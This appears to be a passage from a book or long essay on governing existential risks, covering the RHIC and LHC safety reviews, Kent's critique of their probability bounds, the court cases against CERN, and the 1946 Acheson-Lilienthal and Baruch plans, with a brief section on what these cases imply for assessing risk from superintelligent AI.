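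For strangelets, Busza and colleagues looked at the Moon, which has iron in its surface and no atmosphere to shield it. Over five billion years, cosmic-ray iron has hit lunar iron at RHIC's energy about 2 × 10²² times. A strangelet made on the Moon might be less likely to survive than one made at RHIC, so they divided this number by a million, to get 2 × 10¹⁶. Since the Moon still exists, the chance that one collision makes a dangerous strangelet should be no more than about 1/(2 × 10¹⁶), or 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives an upper bound of 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000, on the chance that RHIC destroys the Earth.

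The factor for survival matters because a cosmic ray hits a lunar nucleus that is standing still, so the debris flies off at high speed and a strangelet in it would probably break up before it stopped. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest and survive. Dar and colleagues pointed out that if collisions made only slow strangelets of this kind, every one made on the Moon would be destroyed, and the Moon's survival would not be evidence that colliders are safe.

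They therefore turned to cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Such collisions are rare, but any slow strangelets they made would drift in the gas between the stars until a new star formed from it. Over ten billion years, the gas that forms a typical star would collect about 10¹⁶ × p strangelets. A single strangelet would turn the star into strange matter, probably in something like a supernova. A typical galaxy has at most about five supernovae per thousand years, and Dar and colleagues assumed that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had raised that rate by half. On that assumption, p is below 10⁻¹⁹, and the chance of disaster over RHIC's ten years is below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million. They called the bound "safe and stringent" and concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years.

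### Deaths within the bounds

Kent objected that a small probability is not reassuring until someone multiplies it by what is at stake. About six billion people were alive at the time, so a 1 in 50 million chance of killing them all is equivalent, on average, to 120 deaths. He doubted that RHIC would have received permission to run if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. The figures depend heavily on which natural collisions count as equivalent to RHIC's:

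| Natural collisions compared with RHIC's | Upper bound on destroying the Earth in ten years | Average deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy (Moon) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, lower energy (Moon) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy (Moon) | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, RHIC's energy (Moon) | none | no limit |
| Cosmic rays meeting in space | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |

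*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (Kent, 2026) uses a bound of 2 in 100,000, which allows about 100,000 deaths among people now alive. That is double the largest probability in the table, and it appears to be an old error. In 2015, Kent corrected his 2003 paper because he had mistakenly doubled the reviewers' weakest bound. Both the doubled and the correct figures are far too high to be reassuring.

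These are upper bounds, and Kent acknowledges that the true risk may well be zero, and is exactly zero if current theory is right. But he argues that if a bound is meant to be reassuring without relying on theory, one should ask whether a risk as high as the bound would be acceptable. Álvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's safety panel and co-wrote the supernova paper, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. However, Kent's calculation is ordinary risk analysis, and he used it only to dispute the claim that the bounds were sufficient on their own.

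The first version of the Brookhaven review had made that claim, saying that a bound of about 1 in 10,000, later improved to 1 in 100,000, left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent has a plausible guess at how four distinguished physicists came to write this. If RHIC were certain to make a dangerous strangelet, the Moon should have produced about 10,000 of them, and its chance of surviving would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The Moon's survival therefore shows that disaster at RHIC is not certain. But if the chance at RHIC is only 1 in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon falls to one, and the Moon survives with probability e⁻¹, or 37%. Its survival is therefore weak evidence against a risk of that size. Rejecting a risk with 95% confidence requires an expected number of three, which makes each lunar bound three times weaker.

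The supernova paper contains a similar mistake. A risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year adds up to one expected disaster in 500 million years, so a machine with that risk would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in the period that Dar and colleagues described as safe.

After Kent's criticisms, Busza and colleagues revised their paper. They removed the reassuring descriptions of the bounds and said they would not try to decide what level of risk was acceptable. They based their revised case on theory and conceded that a determined pessimist could find a way around every limit based on observation alone. Kent thought this was an adequate scientific response. He was more troubled that, as he understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original version, and that Brookhaven's website still directed readers to it in April 2003.

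### The assumptions behind the bounds

In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) deliberately played devil's advocate and described some of the ways the bounds could fail. The bounds from iron collisions fail if gold collisions make dangerous strangelets and iron collisions don't. Comparing gold with gold would avoid the assumption that the two metals behave alike, but too few gold collisions have occurred on the Moon to give any bound.

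The supernova bound holds only if strangelets survive in space for millions of years until a star forms. If they decayed after a second, one made at RHIC would still have time to stop in the surrounding material and start growing, but one made in space would vanish long before it reached a star. Kent also suggested that a strangelet might turn harmless after absorbing hydrogen, the main gas in space, but keep growing among the heavier nuclei on Earth. He found a possible danger in positively charged strangelets too, which others had dismissed. Gravitational pressure inside the Sun could overcome the repulsion that makes them harmless on Earth, so it would be unwise to send old detector parts there.

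All of this is far-fetched, and Kent didn't claim otherwise. In ordinary research, a physicist can ignore an idea with a 1% chance of being right. But a reviewer who relies on a bound of 1 in 50 million must be about that confident that all the assumptions behind it are true. Kent recommended assigning one team to argue for safety and another to find flaws.

Kent based his limit for acceptable risk on British nuclear waste policy, which required designers to keep reducing the risk of an accident that might kill about five people until it was below one in a million a year. Scaling that standard up to six billion deaths gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and counting the loss of future generations lowers it to 10⁻²². Some people at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a much less strict standard, the "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller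 than the natural risk from asteroids, about 10⁻⁹ a year. The supernova bound narrowly fails the asteroid test and exceeds Kent's 10⁻¹⁵ limit by a factor of two million.

Kent makes a good objection to the asteroid test: an unavoidable danger does not entitle anyone to impose an avoidable one on other people. His own risk limits are more open to dispute because, as he admits, they leave out the benefits of the experiment, which might include a small chance of a discovery that saves many lives. But someone who argues from benefits has accepted that the risk is worth discussing, not negligible. Kent thought that people with no stake in the experiment should help to agree on the limit beforehand, whatever it should be.

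### When the safety argument is wrong

The revised review put most of the weight on theory, so the remaining question was how far anyone should trust an argument that looks sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave a formula for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

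A safety report can supply only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is right. Suppose this chance is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The case where the argument is right adds 10⁻⁹ × 0.999, or just under one in a billion, to the total risk. The case where it is flawed adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

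Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that, if every biomedical journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, scientists would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred, so one in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for the chance of a flaw. They distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth. Los Alamos, the laboratory that had ruled out igniting the air, made an error of model when it designed the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb. Its scientists understood the theory but left out a reaction of lithium-7. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

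The Brookhaven review seems to contain a calculation error. Busza and colleagues used a mass of 10⁴ GeV/c² and a radius of 10⁻¹⁵ centimetres for their black-hole figure, but those values make 2GM/Rc² about 10⁻³³, not 10⁻²². The error overstates the danger, so it doesn't weaken their conclusion, but it remained in the revised version.

The formula is hard to use because nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is if the argument is flawed. The supernova paper has about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculate that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is one in a thousand, this adds 3 × 10⁻⁶ to the risk, which is 150 times the paper's own bound. If it is one in a million, this adds only 3 × 10⁻⁹, which hardly matters. A physicist who trusts the independent theoretical case against strangelets can reasonably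 choose one in a million or a much lower number. The formula shows that the case for the collider's safety depended on a number the reviewers had not estimated, but it doesn't show that the collider was dangerous.

In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument from the Earth's survival. Even if such disasters were common, observers would exist only on planets that had escaped them, and would see the same reassuring past that we do. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The problem is most severe for vacuum decay, which would leave no one alive to observe it. It affects the supernova argument much less, because people can survive the explosions of distant stars and count them.

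Tegmark and Bostrom got around the problem by considering when planets form. If disasters were frequent, most surviving observers would live on planets that had formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. According to Ord and colleagues, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that the risk from accelerators was below 10⁻¹² a year. Ord and colleagues use this case to show that experts can miss an important flaw. Correcting the flaw also led to a tighter bound than the 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year in the supernova paper. The new bound relies on its own assumptions, including a complicated model of planet formation.

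### The Large Hadron Collider

The public argument over CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was mostly about black holes. According to some theories with extra dimensions of space, the LHC could make microscopic ones. Physicists expected these to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process Stephen Hawking had predicted. But some physicists had also proposed using the LHC to test whether Hawking radiation exists, and critics asked how CERN could rely on an effect it had not yet observed.

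Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered in 2008 with three arguments, each of which applies if the ones before it fail. As Ord and colleagues summarise them, the rapid evaporation of black holes follows from several different physical theories. If black holes were stable, cosmic rays would have been making them on Earth for billions of years, and those with an electric charge would have stopped inside the planet. The Earth's survival therefore shows that stable black holes can be dangerous only if they shed their charge quickly, but the physics that would let them do so would probably also make them evaporate.

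The last argument covers the possibility that black holes are both stable and neutral. Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast one would grow inside the Earth. In some cases, its growth would take longer than the planet's natural lifetime. In the cases where it would grow faster, cosmic rays would also have created black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. These stars would have disappeared long ago, but astronomers still see them.

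Ord and colleagues praised this design. If three independent arguments each had a one in a hundred chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. The true figure would be higher because the arguments share much of their physics and so aren't fully independent. The combined case is still much stronger than the one Brookhaven had in 1999.

They nevertheless thought it should not settle the question. Suppose that society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the total probability of a catastrophe that killed everyone would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued that it was that low. They wanted a group with expertise beyond theoretical physics to examine the question,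 but predicted that CERN would probably go ahead without this, and it did.

Both colliders have since run for years without harm, but that would be likely even if the risk had been 1 in 100,000, so it doesn't show whether the reviewers were careful enough. Kent recalls that in 2000 many colleagues resisted the basic point that a risk has to be weighed by its impact as well as its probability. He believes that the arguments CERN scientists offered then would meet much stronger resistance today because of the research centres on existential risk at Cambridge and Oxford. He also warns that anyone can invent a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging, and that an institution that responded to every such invention would never do anything.

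### Improbable disasters and AI

The philosopher Price (2023) thinks that public debate about AI repeats the mistake that Kent found among physicists. His title, *Big Bang, Low Bar*, is his proposed slogan for the rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. His main example is a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and dismissed warnings as fearmongering. Price, who used to direct one of the Cambridge centres, replies that leading AI researchers disagree about the danger, and that people need to be nearly certain to set it aside but not to investigate it.

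His warning about ignoring experts comes from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had recommended delaying the launch because cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials were "appalled" by the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA's management was aiming for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while the agency's engineers put the risk near 1 in 100.

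Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. This is still lax by Kent's method, because a one in ten million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 800 deaths on average. Price doesn't think Pascal's mugging is a problem here, since the probabilities that AI researchers mention are far from tiny. People can use his rule to decide when to investigate a danger, but not to find out how large it is.

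Physicists could estimate the danger from colliders because similar collisions had already happened many times in nature. They could count those collisions, check whether any had caused a disaster, and calculate the highest risk consistent with finding none. This method doesn't work for superintelligence because nobody has observed an AI far more intelligent than its builders, so there are no harmless cases from which to calculate a limit on the risk.

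Experience with weaker AI models is poor evidence that a more capable one is safe. Dar and colleagues knew that the Earth had survived earlier heavy-ion experiments at lower energies, but they did not rely on this because dangerous strangelets might appear only at higher energies. A superintelligent system might likewise be dangerous because of abilities that earlier models lacked.

The reviewers also relied on a well-tested theory of matter. We have no comparable theory of how a superintelligent system would behave, so a developer who claimed a one in a billion risk would be relying on an argument much more likely to be flawed than Brookhaven's. The formula of Ord and colleagues barely changes an estimate such as Hinton's 10 to 20 percent, because that estimate is already large compared with a small chance of error. But nobody can check his estimate against a natural record either, so a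 body deciding whether to allow such a system would have to rely mainly on expert judgement.

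## Who had the power to stop a collider?

The laboratories that built the colliders also relied on expert judgement, and they chose the experts. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) traces who commissioned, wrote and received each safety review. Johnson is an American law professor and a critic of CERN, so his account is not neutral, but it is detailed and most of its facts are easy to check.

### The reviewers and their employers

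Brookhaven's director chose four physicists for the 1999 review. Two worked at MIT, one worked at Yale, and the fourth, Wilczek, had set off the alarm himself. Dar and two other theorists at CERN wrote the other reassuring paper of that year. CERN planned to collide heavy nuclei in its next machine, the LHC, so a finding against RHIC would have counted against the LHC too.

Francesco Calogero, an Italian theoretical physicist and former secretary general of the Pugwash disarmament conferences, complained in 2000 that the RHIC reports sometimes seemed "biased towards allaying fears". He had discussed the matter privately with many colleagues and thought most of them cared more about public relations than complete objectivity.

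In 2003, a panel that CERN presented as independent reported on the safety of the LHC. In 2007, when the machine was nearly complete and the public was still asking questions, CERN's management set up a second group, which it did not present as independent. The group's five members, including Ellis and Giudice, gave CERN's Theory Division as their address, though one had a permanent post in Moscow. They relied heavily on the black-hole paper by Giddings and Mangano. Mangano belonged to the group, so he was helping to assess his own work. Giddings worked at the University of California and had no official tie to CERN while writing the paper, but CERN had already granted him a visiting position, which he held in 2009.

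CERN published the paper and the group's report only after its Scientific Policy Committee, which advises the governing council, had approved both. Johnson noticed that the wording grew stronger at each stage. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The safety group wrote of "no conceivable danger", and the committee thought the work excluded "any possibility" of danger. Perhaps they all believed the same thing and some put it more bluntly. But the committee also cited the survival of the Sun, among other bodies, as proof of safety, whereas Giddings and Mangano had relied on much denser stars. An outside reader might have caught the discrepancy before publication.

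In August 2008 an outside reader, Rainer Plaga, argued that the paper had not ruled out all risk and proposed raising the LHC's energy in steps. Plaga was an astrophysicist employed by the German government, but he wrote in a private capacity. Giddings and Mangano answered one of his two arguments within 19 days. By late 2009 they had not answered the other, according to Johnson, and no one had the power to make them do so.

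Most physicists considered the matter settled. KET's *Der LHC ist sicher* (2008), a statement by the committee of German particle physicists, ruled out any black hole that could swallow the Earth. Professional societies in Britain and the United States also endorsed CERN's conclusions. These bodies were separate from CERN, but CERN says that half the world's particle physicists come to it for their research, so there were few experts with no stake in the LHC. Lübbert's *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (2008) examined the black-hole question for the research service of the German parliament, which informs members but has no power to make decisions.

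The timing of the reviews mattered as much as their authorship. Johnson dates the decision to build the LHC to 1991, twelve years before the first of its two safety reports. By 2008, a reviewer who found a serious problem would have been asking twenty governments to abandon a machine they had already paid billions of dollars for.

### Immunity

European states founded CERN as an intergovernmental organisation through a convention signed in 1953. It had 20 member states when the lawsuits began. Each member state has one vote on the CERN Council, which takes most decisions by simple majority and appoints the director-general.

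The convention makes CERN a legal person in every member state, able to own property and sign contracts there. A 2004 protocol also gives it immunity from the members' courts for its official activities, and older agreements with Switzerland and France protect it in the two countries where its tunnel lies. This kind of immunity makes sense because without it, a judge in one host country could take over a project that belongs to twenty. But it meant that people who feared the LHC could not make CERN defend itself in the courts nearest to it. In 2008, a Swiss court dismissed a case against CERN because of this immunity.

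Opponents therefore took legal action against governments. One group, which included the German biochemist Otto Rössler, asked the European Court of Human Rights to block the collider's start-up, planned for September 10, 2008. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reports that the court refused but had yet to decide whether the experiment violated the right to life. Johnson adds that the refusal came in a short e-mail that gave no reasons.

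### The case in Hawaii

Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner filed the American case in March 2008. Wagner had written the letter about black holes that Wilczek answered in 1999, and he had sued over RHIC too. The two men wanted an injunction forbidding the LHC to operate until the US government had complied with the National Environmental Policy Act. That law requires a federal agency to publish an environmental impact statement before any "major Federal action" that significantly affects the environment.

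In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii asked whether the American part in the LHC was large enough to count as a major federal action. The answer depended on money and control. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than 10% of an estimated construction cost of $5.84 billion. Courts in earlier cases had found shares of 10%, 6% and 1.6% too small. The United States had also helped build 38 of the LHC's roughly 1,890 superconducting magnets. It was an observer on the CERN Council and had no vote.

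Gillmor concluded that she had no jurisdiction and dismissed the case on September 26, sixteen days after the start-up. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists" but belonged in the political process. Even a victory would have gained the plaintiffs little, since the law requires only that an agency study the effects of what it plans to do.

Wagner appealed and lost again. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that he lacked standing, the right to bring a case. A plaintiff must face a credible threat of harm, and the judges considered his fear speculative. He also had to show that the defendant was causing the harm and that the court could prevent it. The American government did not control the LHC, so an order against the government could not have stopped the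 machine, and Wagner had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit.

### The case in Germany

A German woman living in Zurich came closer to a ruling on the danger itself. Germany, unlike the United States, had a vote at CERN, and she asked the courts to make her government use its powers there to keep the LHC at energies that older colliders had already reached. Administrative courts in Cologne and Münster refused her an emergency order, and she took the case to Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010).

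Under the court's standard, the worse the possible harm, the less probable it needs to be before the government must act, and a disaster of apocalyptic size must be "practically excluded" given current science. If scientists can seriously discuss how such a disaster might happen, a government that takes part in the experiment must take precautions or withdraw. Price later proposed a similar rule for AI.

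The complainant lost because the court also required her to explain coherently, and with reasonable expertise, how the disaster would come about. It was not enough to say that nobody had disproved it, however great the feared harm. The judges thought it was the government's job to weigh the opposing scientific views. A court could check whether the government had done so responsibly, but could not substitute its own assessment. The judges also left open whether the state's duty to protect its citizens applies at all when the danger comes from an international organisation.

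Her main case went on for another two and a half years. According to *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012), the Münster court rejected it in October 2012 because it saw no evidence to doubt CERN's safety reports. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* quotes an official summary that calls a hazard "impossible" given the state of science. That is nearly a ruling on the physics, but the judges based it on accepting the reports of 2003 and 2008, and CERN's theorists had written the second. By the time of the ruling, the LHC had been colliding protons for almost three years.

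### Judging the review instead of the physics

Johnson thought that courts could do better than this without pretending to be physicists. American judges rarely forbid something merely because it is risky, but they have done so. In a 1946 case, a railway tried to stop a coal company from removing the pillars of rock that held up its mine, because the hillside might slide onto the tracks. Experts were evenly divided on whether this was a danger. The trial judge refused an injunction, partly because a landslide would kill someone only if it happened at exactly the wrong moment, but the appeals court reversed his decision.

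The landslide was a more familiar kind of accident than the disaster feared from a collider. A judge normally weighs the likely harm against the cost of stopping the activity, but this method fails if the harm is the end of the world and the judge has no way to estimate how likely it is. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, tried the calculation for RHIC in a 2004 book and concluded that the collider was probably not worth the risk, but his conclusion depended on a probability that physicists disputed.

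Johnson proposes instead that courts examine how far the safety argument deserves to be trusted. A court would ask whether the underlying theory might be defective, whether the scientists might have made mistakes, whether anyone had been credulous or neglectful, and whether bias or outside influence had affected the result. A judge can investigate much of this with ordinary legal skills. Without knowing any physics, a judge can learn that the 2003 LHC report relied on black holes evaporating, that the 2008 report rested mainly on evidence from stars instead, and that Kent had found errors in both of the 1999 papers, and can find out even more easily who employed the reviewers.

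An inquiry of this kind can find weaknesses in a safety argument, but it cannot estimate the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which is the missing number in Ord and colleagues' formula. A judge who found serious faults in a safety review would therefore have good grounds to order a better one, but little basis for closing the collider permanently.

### The sponsor as its own judge

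Johnson's later article, *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), turned from CERN to the American government, which sponsored RHIC through its Department of Energy. He found that the law mostly lets such an agency decide for itself what risk is acceptable. People can sue the government for negligence only where Congress has allowed it, and the statute that allows it excludes decisions left to an agency's discretion. That statute also provides only for compensation afterwards, which is useless if nobody survives. The main statute on judicial review of agencies contains almost nothing about dangerous experiments. Congress passed both laws in 1946, before agencies ran science on this scale.

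He thinks agencies use this freedom badly because they have a stake in the outcome. An experiment's sponsor gets the discoveries and prestige, while everyone bears the risk. The same imbalance drives the developers in Gan's model. Scientists also tend to misjudge the risks of their own work, and politicians are unlikely to correct them about a danger that sounds like science fiction.

Johnson's most striking evidence is that the US government held private companies to a stricter standard than itself. American regulators often step in when a company's activity has a one in a million chance of killing a single person. The Department of Energy started RHIC after its reviewers had described an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth as comfortable. The comparison is a little unfair, because the reviewers believed the real risk was far below that limit. Still, the department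 could accept that judgment itself, while a company would have had to convince a regulator. Johnson also reports that by 2016 the department had upgraded RHIC and extended its programme without a new safety assessment.

He wants judges to review such decisions without deferring to the agency. The German constitutional court took the opposite view, that judges have no standard of their own to set against expert assessment. Both have a point, since judges are poorly equipped to decide whether strangelets exist but can competently ask who ruled them out. The German court did require the government to use every source of knowledge, but it did not discuss who had written the safety reports.

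### Baseless claims and obstruction

Physicists replied that there was nothing to review. Wilczek and two other physicists submitted a brief in the Hawaii case, and on appeal they complained that the plaintiffs had presented it as support. The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which filed their second brief, called the claim purely speculative and lacking in credibility. John Ellis, a member of CERN's safety group, LSAG, told colleagues in August 2008 that the best way to end the argument was to get the LHC running: "Within a few weeks time, we will know that LSAG was right." As Johnson points out, a few weeks of operation would not have shown that. In the scenarios that worried people, a black hole would grow unnoticed inside the Earth for years or much longer.

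The fear of obstruction is a better argument, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court put it most clearly. If a court accepted any warning that nobody could disprove, opponents could block any research project by inventing a warning to fit it. Physicists had some reason to feel vulnerable. One senior CERN scientist believed that most of the member governments were waiting for an excuse to shut the laboratory down.

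That justifies making critics meet a standard before they can delay anything, but not letting the laboratory choose the reviewers. An outside review need not take long, and the LHC programme could have survived a few months' wait for one, since it survived a longer delay after a faulty electrical connection ruptured the collider's helium enclosure in September 2008. Repairs took more than a year, and CERN then decided to start at half the design energy, which was close to the cautious start Plaga had asked for.

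Scientists have sometimes accepted a delay without being forced to. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, describes how the molecular biologist Paul Berg and his colleagues called in the 1970s for a voluntary halt to some experiments that recombined DNA from different organisms. No one had shown that the experiments were harmful, but researchers apparently complied until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety guidelines in 1975. The conference was not very independent either, since it brought together about 150 molecular biologists but only a few lawyers and one bioethicist, and it kept biological warfare off the agenda. But the biologists spoke up before doing the experiments, when they had little to lose by waiting.

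### CERN and the four tests

CERN easily meets the first test. It was the leading actor, with a machine designed for seven times the energy of its nearest rival. Its Council bound twenty states by majority vote. Verification was hardly a problem, because thousands of visiting physicists worked on the experiments and wanted to publish the results.

CERN's governance does much worse on the power to stop a collider. The Council could have ordered a delay, but its members were the states that had paid for the collider, and its advice came from the committee that had praised the safety report. Outside CERN, the courts either lacked jurisdiction or deferred to a government, and the German government had only one of the Council's twenty votes. Johnson imagines a worldwide accelerator safety administration whose rules a court could simply have enforced, but notes that none existed. The power to stop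 the collider was this weak even though CERN had little reason to hurry, since no competitor was about to overtake it.

None of these reviews or lawsuits stopped a collider from operating, even for a day. The US Congress had cancelled the partly built Superconducting Super Collider in Texas in 1993, but it did so to save money.

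## Why did the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy fail?

In 1946 the United States proposed an international body to control atomic energy, with far greater powers than Johnson's worldwide accelerator safety administration, which was never created. The body would have owned the world's uranium mines and run the plants that made material for bombs. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would eventually have given them up. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

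The idea of international control predates the bombing of Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study this history for lessons about AI and other dangerous technologies. They begin in 1944, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt that an arms race was coming and urged them to negotiate with the Soviet Union. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". By December 1945, however, the State Department had its own plan for international control, and Stalin had agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission to discuss it. The department then asked five consultants to work out a detailed American proposal for the commission.

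### The limits of inspection

The consultants were David Lilienthal, who ran a government power utility, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, and three company executives. People usually call their work the Acheson-Lilienthal report, because Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee that supervised them. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected as unworkable the obvious scheme, in which states promise not to build bombs and inspectors check that they keep the promise.

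The consultants' main reason was that a state takes most of the same steps to produce nuclear power as to build bombs. Inspectors would have to work out what the owner of a legal plant intended to do with its product. Guarding one large uranium enrichment plant against theft by its own government would take about 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of the country's scientists. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they were watching, because they couldn't look for a factory if they had never heard of the principle it worked on. The consultants doubted that good scientists would take the job.

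They also thought that inspection would damage the trust it depended on. Every visit would challenge a nation's good faith, and a state that suspected its rival of cheating would have a strong reason to start a secret programme of its own.

### An international owner

The consultants kept inspection but tried to make it much easier. They proposed giving an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations a monopoly on everything they classed as dangerous: mining uranium and thorium, enriching uranium, making plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. States and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine and science, and could run small research reactors and some power reactors under licence.

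Under these rules, anyone other than the Authority who opened a uranium mine would break the agreement, whatever the mine's purpose. Inspectors can spot an illegal mine more easily than they can prove that ore from a legal one went into a bomb. The scheme relied on the fact that uranium is the only natural material able to sustain a chain reaction, and on the geologists' view that rich deposits occur only under special conditions. The Authority would also do its own research, so that its staff would understand new methods and recognise them elsewhere.

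No guard force could stop a great power from seizing a plant on its own soil, so the consultants wanted to spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles among several countries. A seizure would warn the other countries, which could then take over similar plants on their own soil.

The licensed power reactors were the plan's weakest technical part. They were to run on "denatured" fuel, uranium or plutonium mixed with another isotope so that it could not readily be used in a bomb. The consultants admitted that a state could remove the added isotope, but thought this would take a large effort. Doubts soon surfaced. The State Department's press release *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), issued twelve days after the report itself, announced that General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, had called scientists together to assess the method. Zaidi and Dafoe say denaturing does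 not work. The line between safe and dangerous activities was therefore less secure than the consultants believed, though the negotiations broke down for other reasons.

### Baruch and the veto

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report and rewrote parts of it. He opened *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his June 14 speech to the UN commission, by telling the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead".

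Baruch took most mining and refining away from the Authority and left it to private companies. More importantly, he added punishment, whereas the earlier report, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, which could include atomic attack, and wanted to abolish the Security Council veto in atomic matters so that no permanent member could protect itself or an ally.

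Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto was the wrong thing to fight over. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out in September that if a state broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, even by declaring war, without a Security Council vote. Only the threat of war was likely to deter a great power that wanted the bomb from cheating, and removing the veto added little to that threat. But Baruch had told the American public that the issue was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

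The Soviet Union had a practical reason to want the veto. Most UN members at the time sided with the United States, so without a veto the Soviet government would have had to accept the decisions of a body in which it could expect to be outvoted.

### The order of steps

The consultants, Barnard and colleagues, had left the timetable open, though they said the Authority should start by surveying and controlling raw materials. They thought the order in which the United States gave up its advantages would not affect whether the system worked, but might decide whether other states accepted it. The United States could go on making bombs when the Authority was founded and would stop at some later stage. They assured readers that if the scheme collapsed at any point, the United States would still be in a favourable position.

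That assurance was meant for Americans, but it gave the Soviet Union reason for distrust. Baruch added to that distrust by insisting on a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could collect the information and then withdraw.

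Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order on June 19. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report of the time, every state would promise not to make or use atomic weapons, destroy its existing stocks within three months, and pass laws within six months to punish violators severely. Two committees under the Security Council would handle compliance and the exchange of scientific information, and the veto would remain. The Otago Daily Times' *Soviet's Proposal* (1946) carried the objection that the ban would have no inspection or sanctions unless the Security Council approved them, which seemed unlikely.

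The two sides disagreed about who should take the larger risk at the start:

| | Baruch's order | Gromyko's order |
|---|---|---|
| What the United States gives up early | Very little | All its bombs |
| What the Soviet Union gives up early | Secrecy about its uranium and its progress | No weapons, since it has none |
| If the agreement then collapses | The United States has its bombs and the results of the survey | The United States has its plants and expertise, but no bombs and little knowledge of the Soviet project |

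As in the stag hunt, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted to hold back alone, so each proposed that the other go first. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on atomicarchive.com, the United States would not surrender the bomb before controls were working partly because it was bringing its soldiers home while Soviet troops remained in eastern Europe.

### From the vote to the Soviet test

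Neither side changed its position in the six months after Baruch's speech. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, arrived in New York sounding conciliatory, then attacked both the plan and Baruch personally in front of the General Assembly. The commission had to report to the Security Council by December 31, and Baruch pressed for a decision before then. On December 30 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American principles, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

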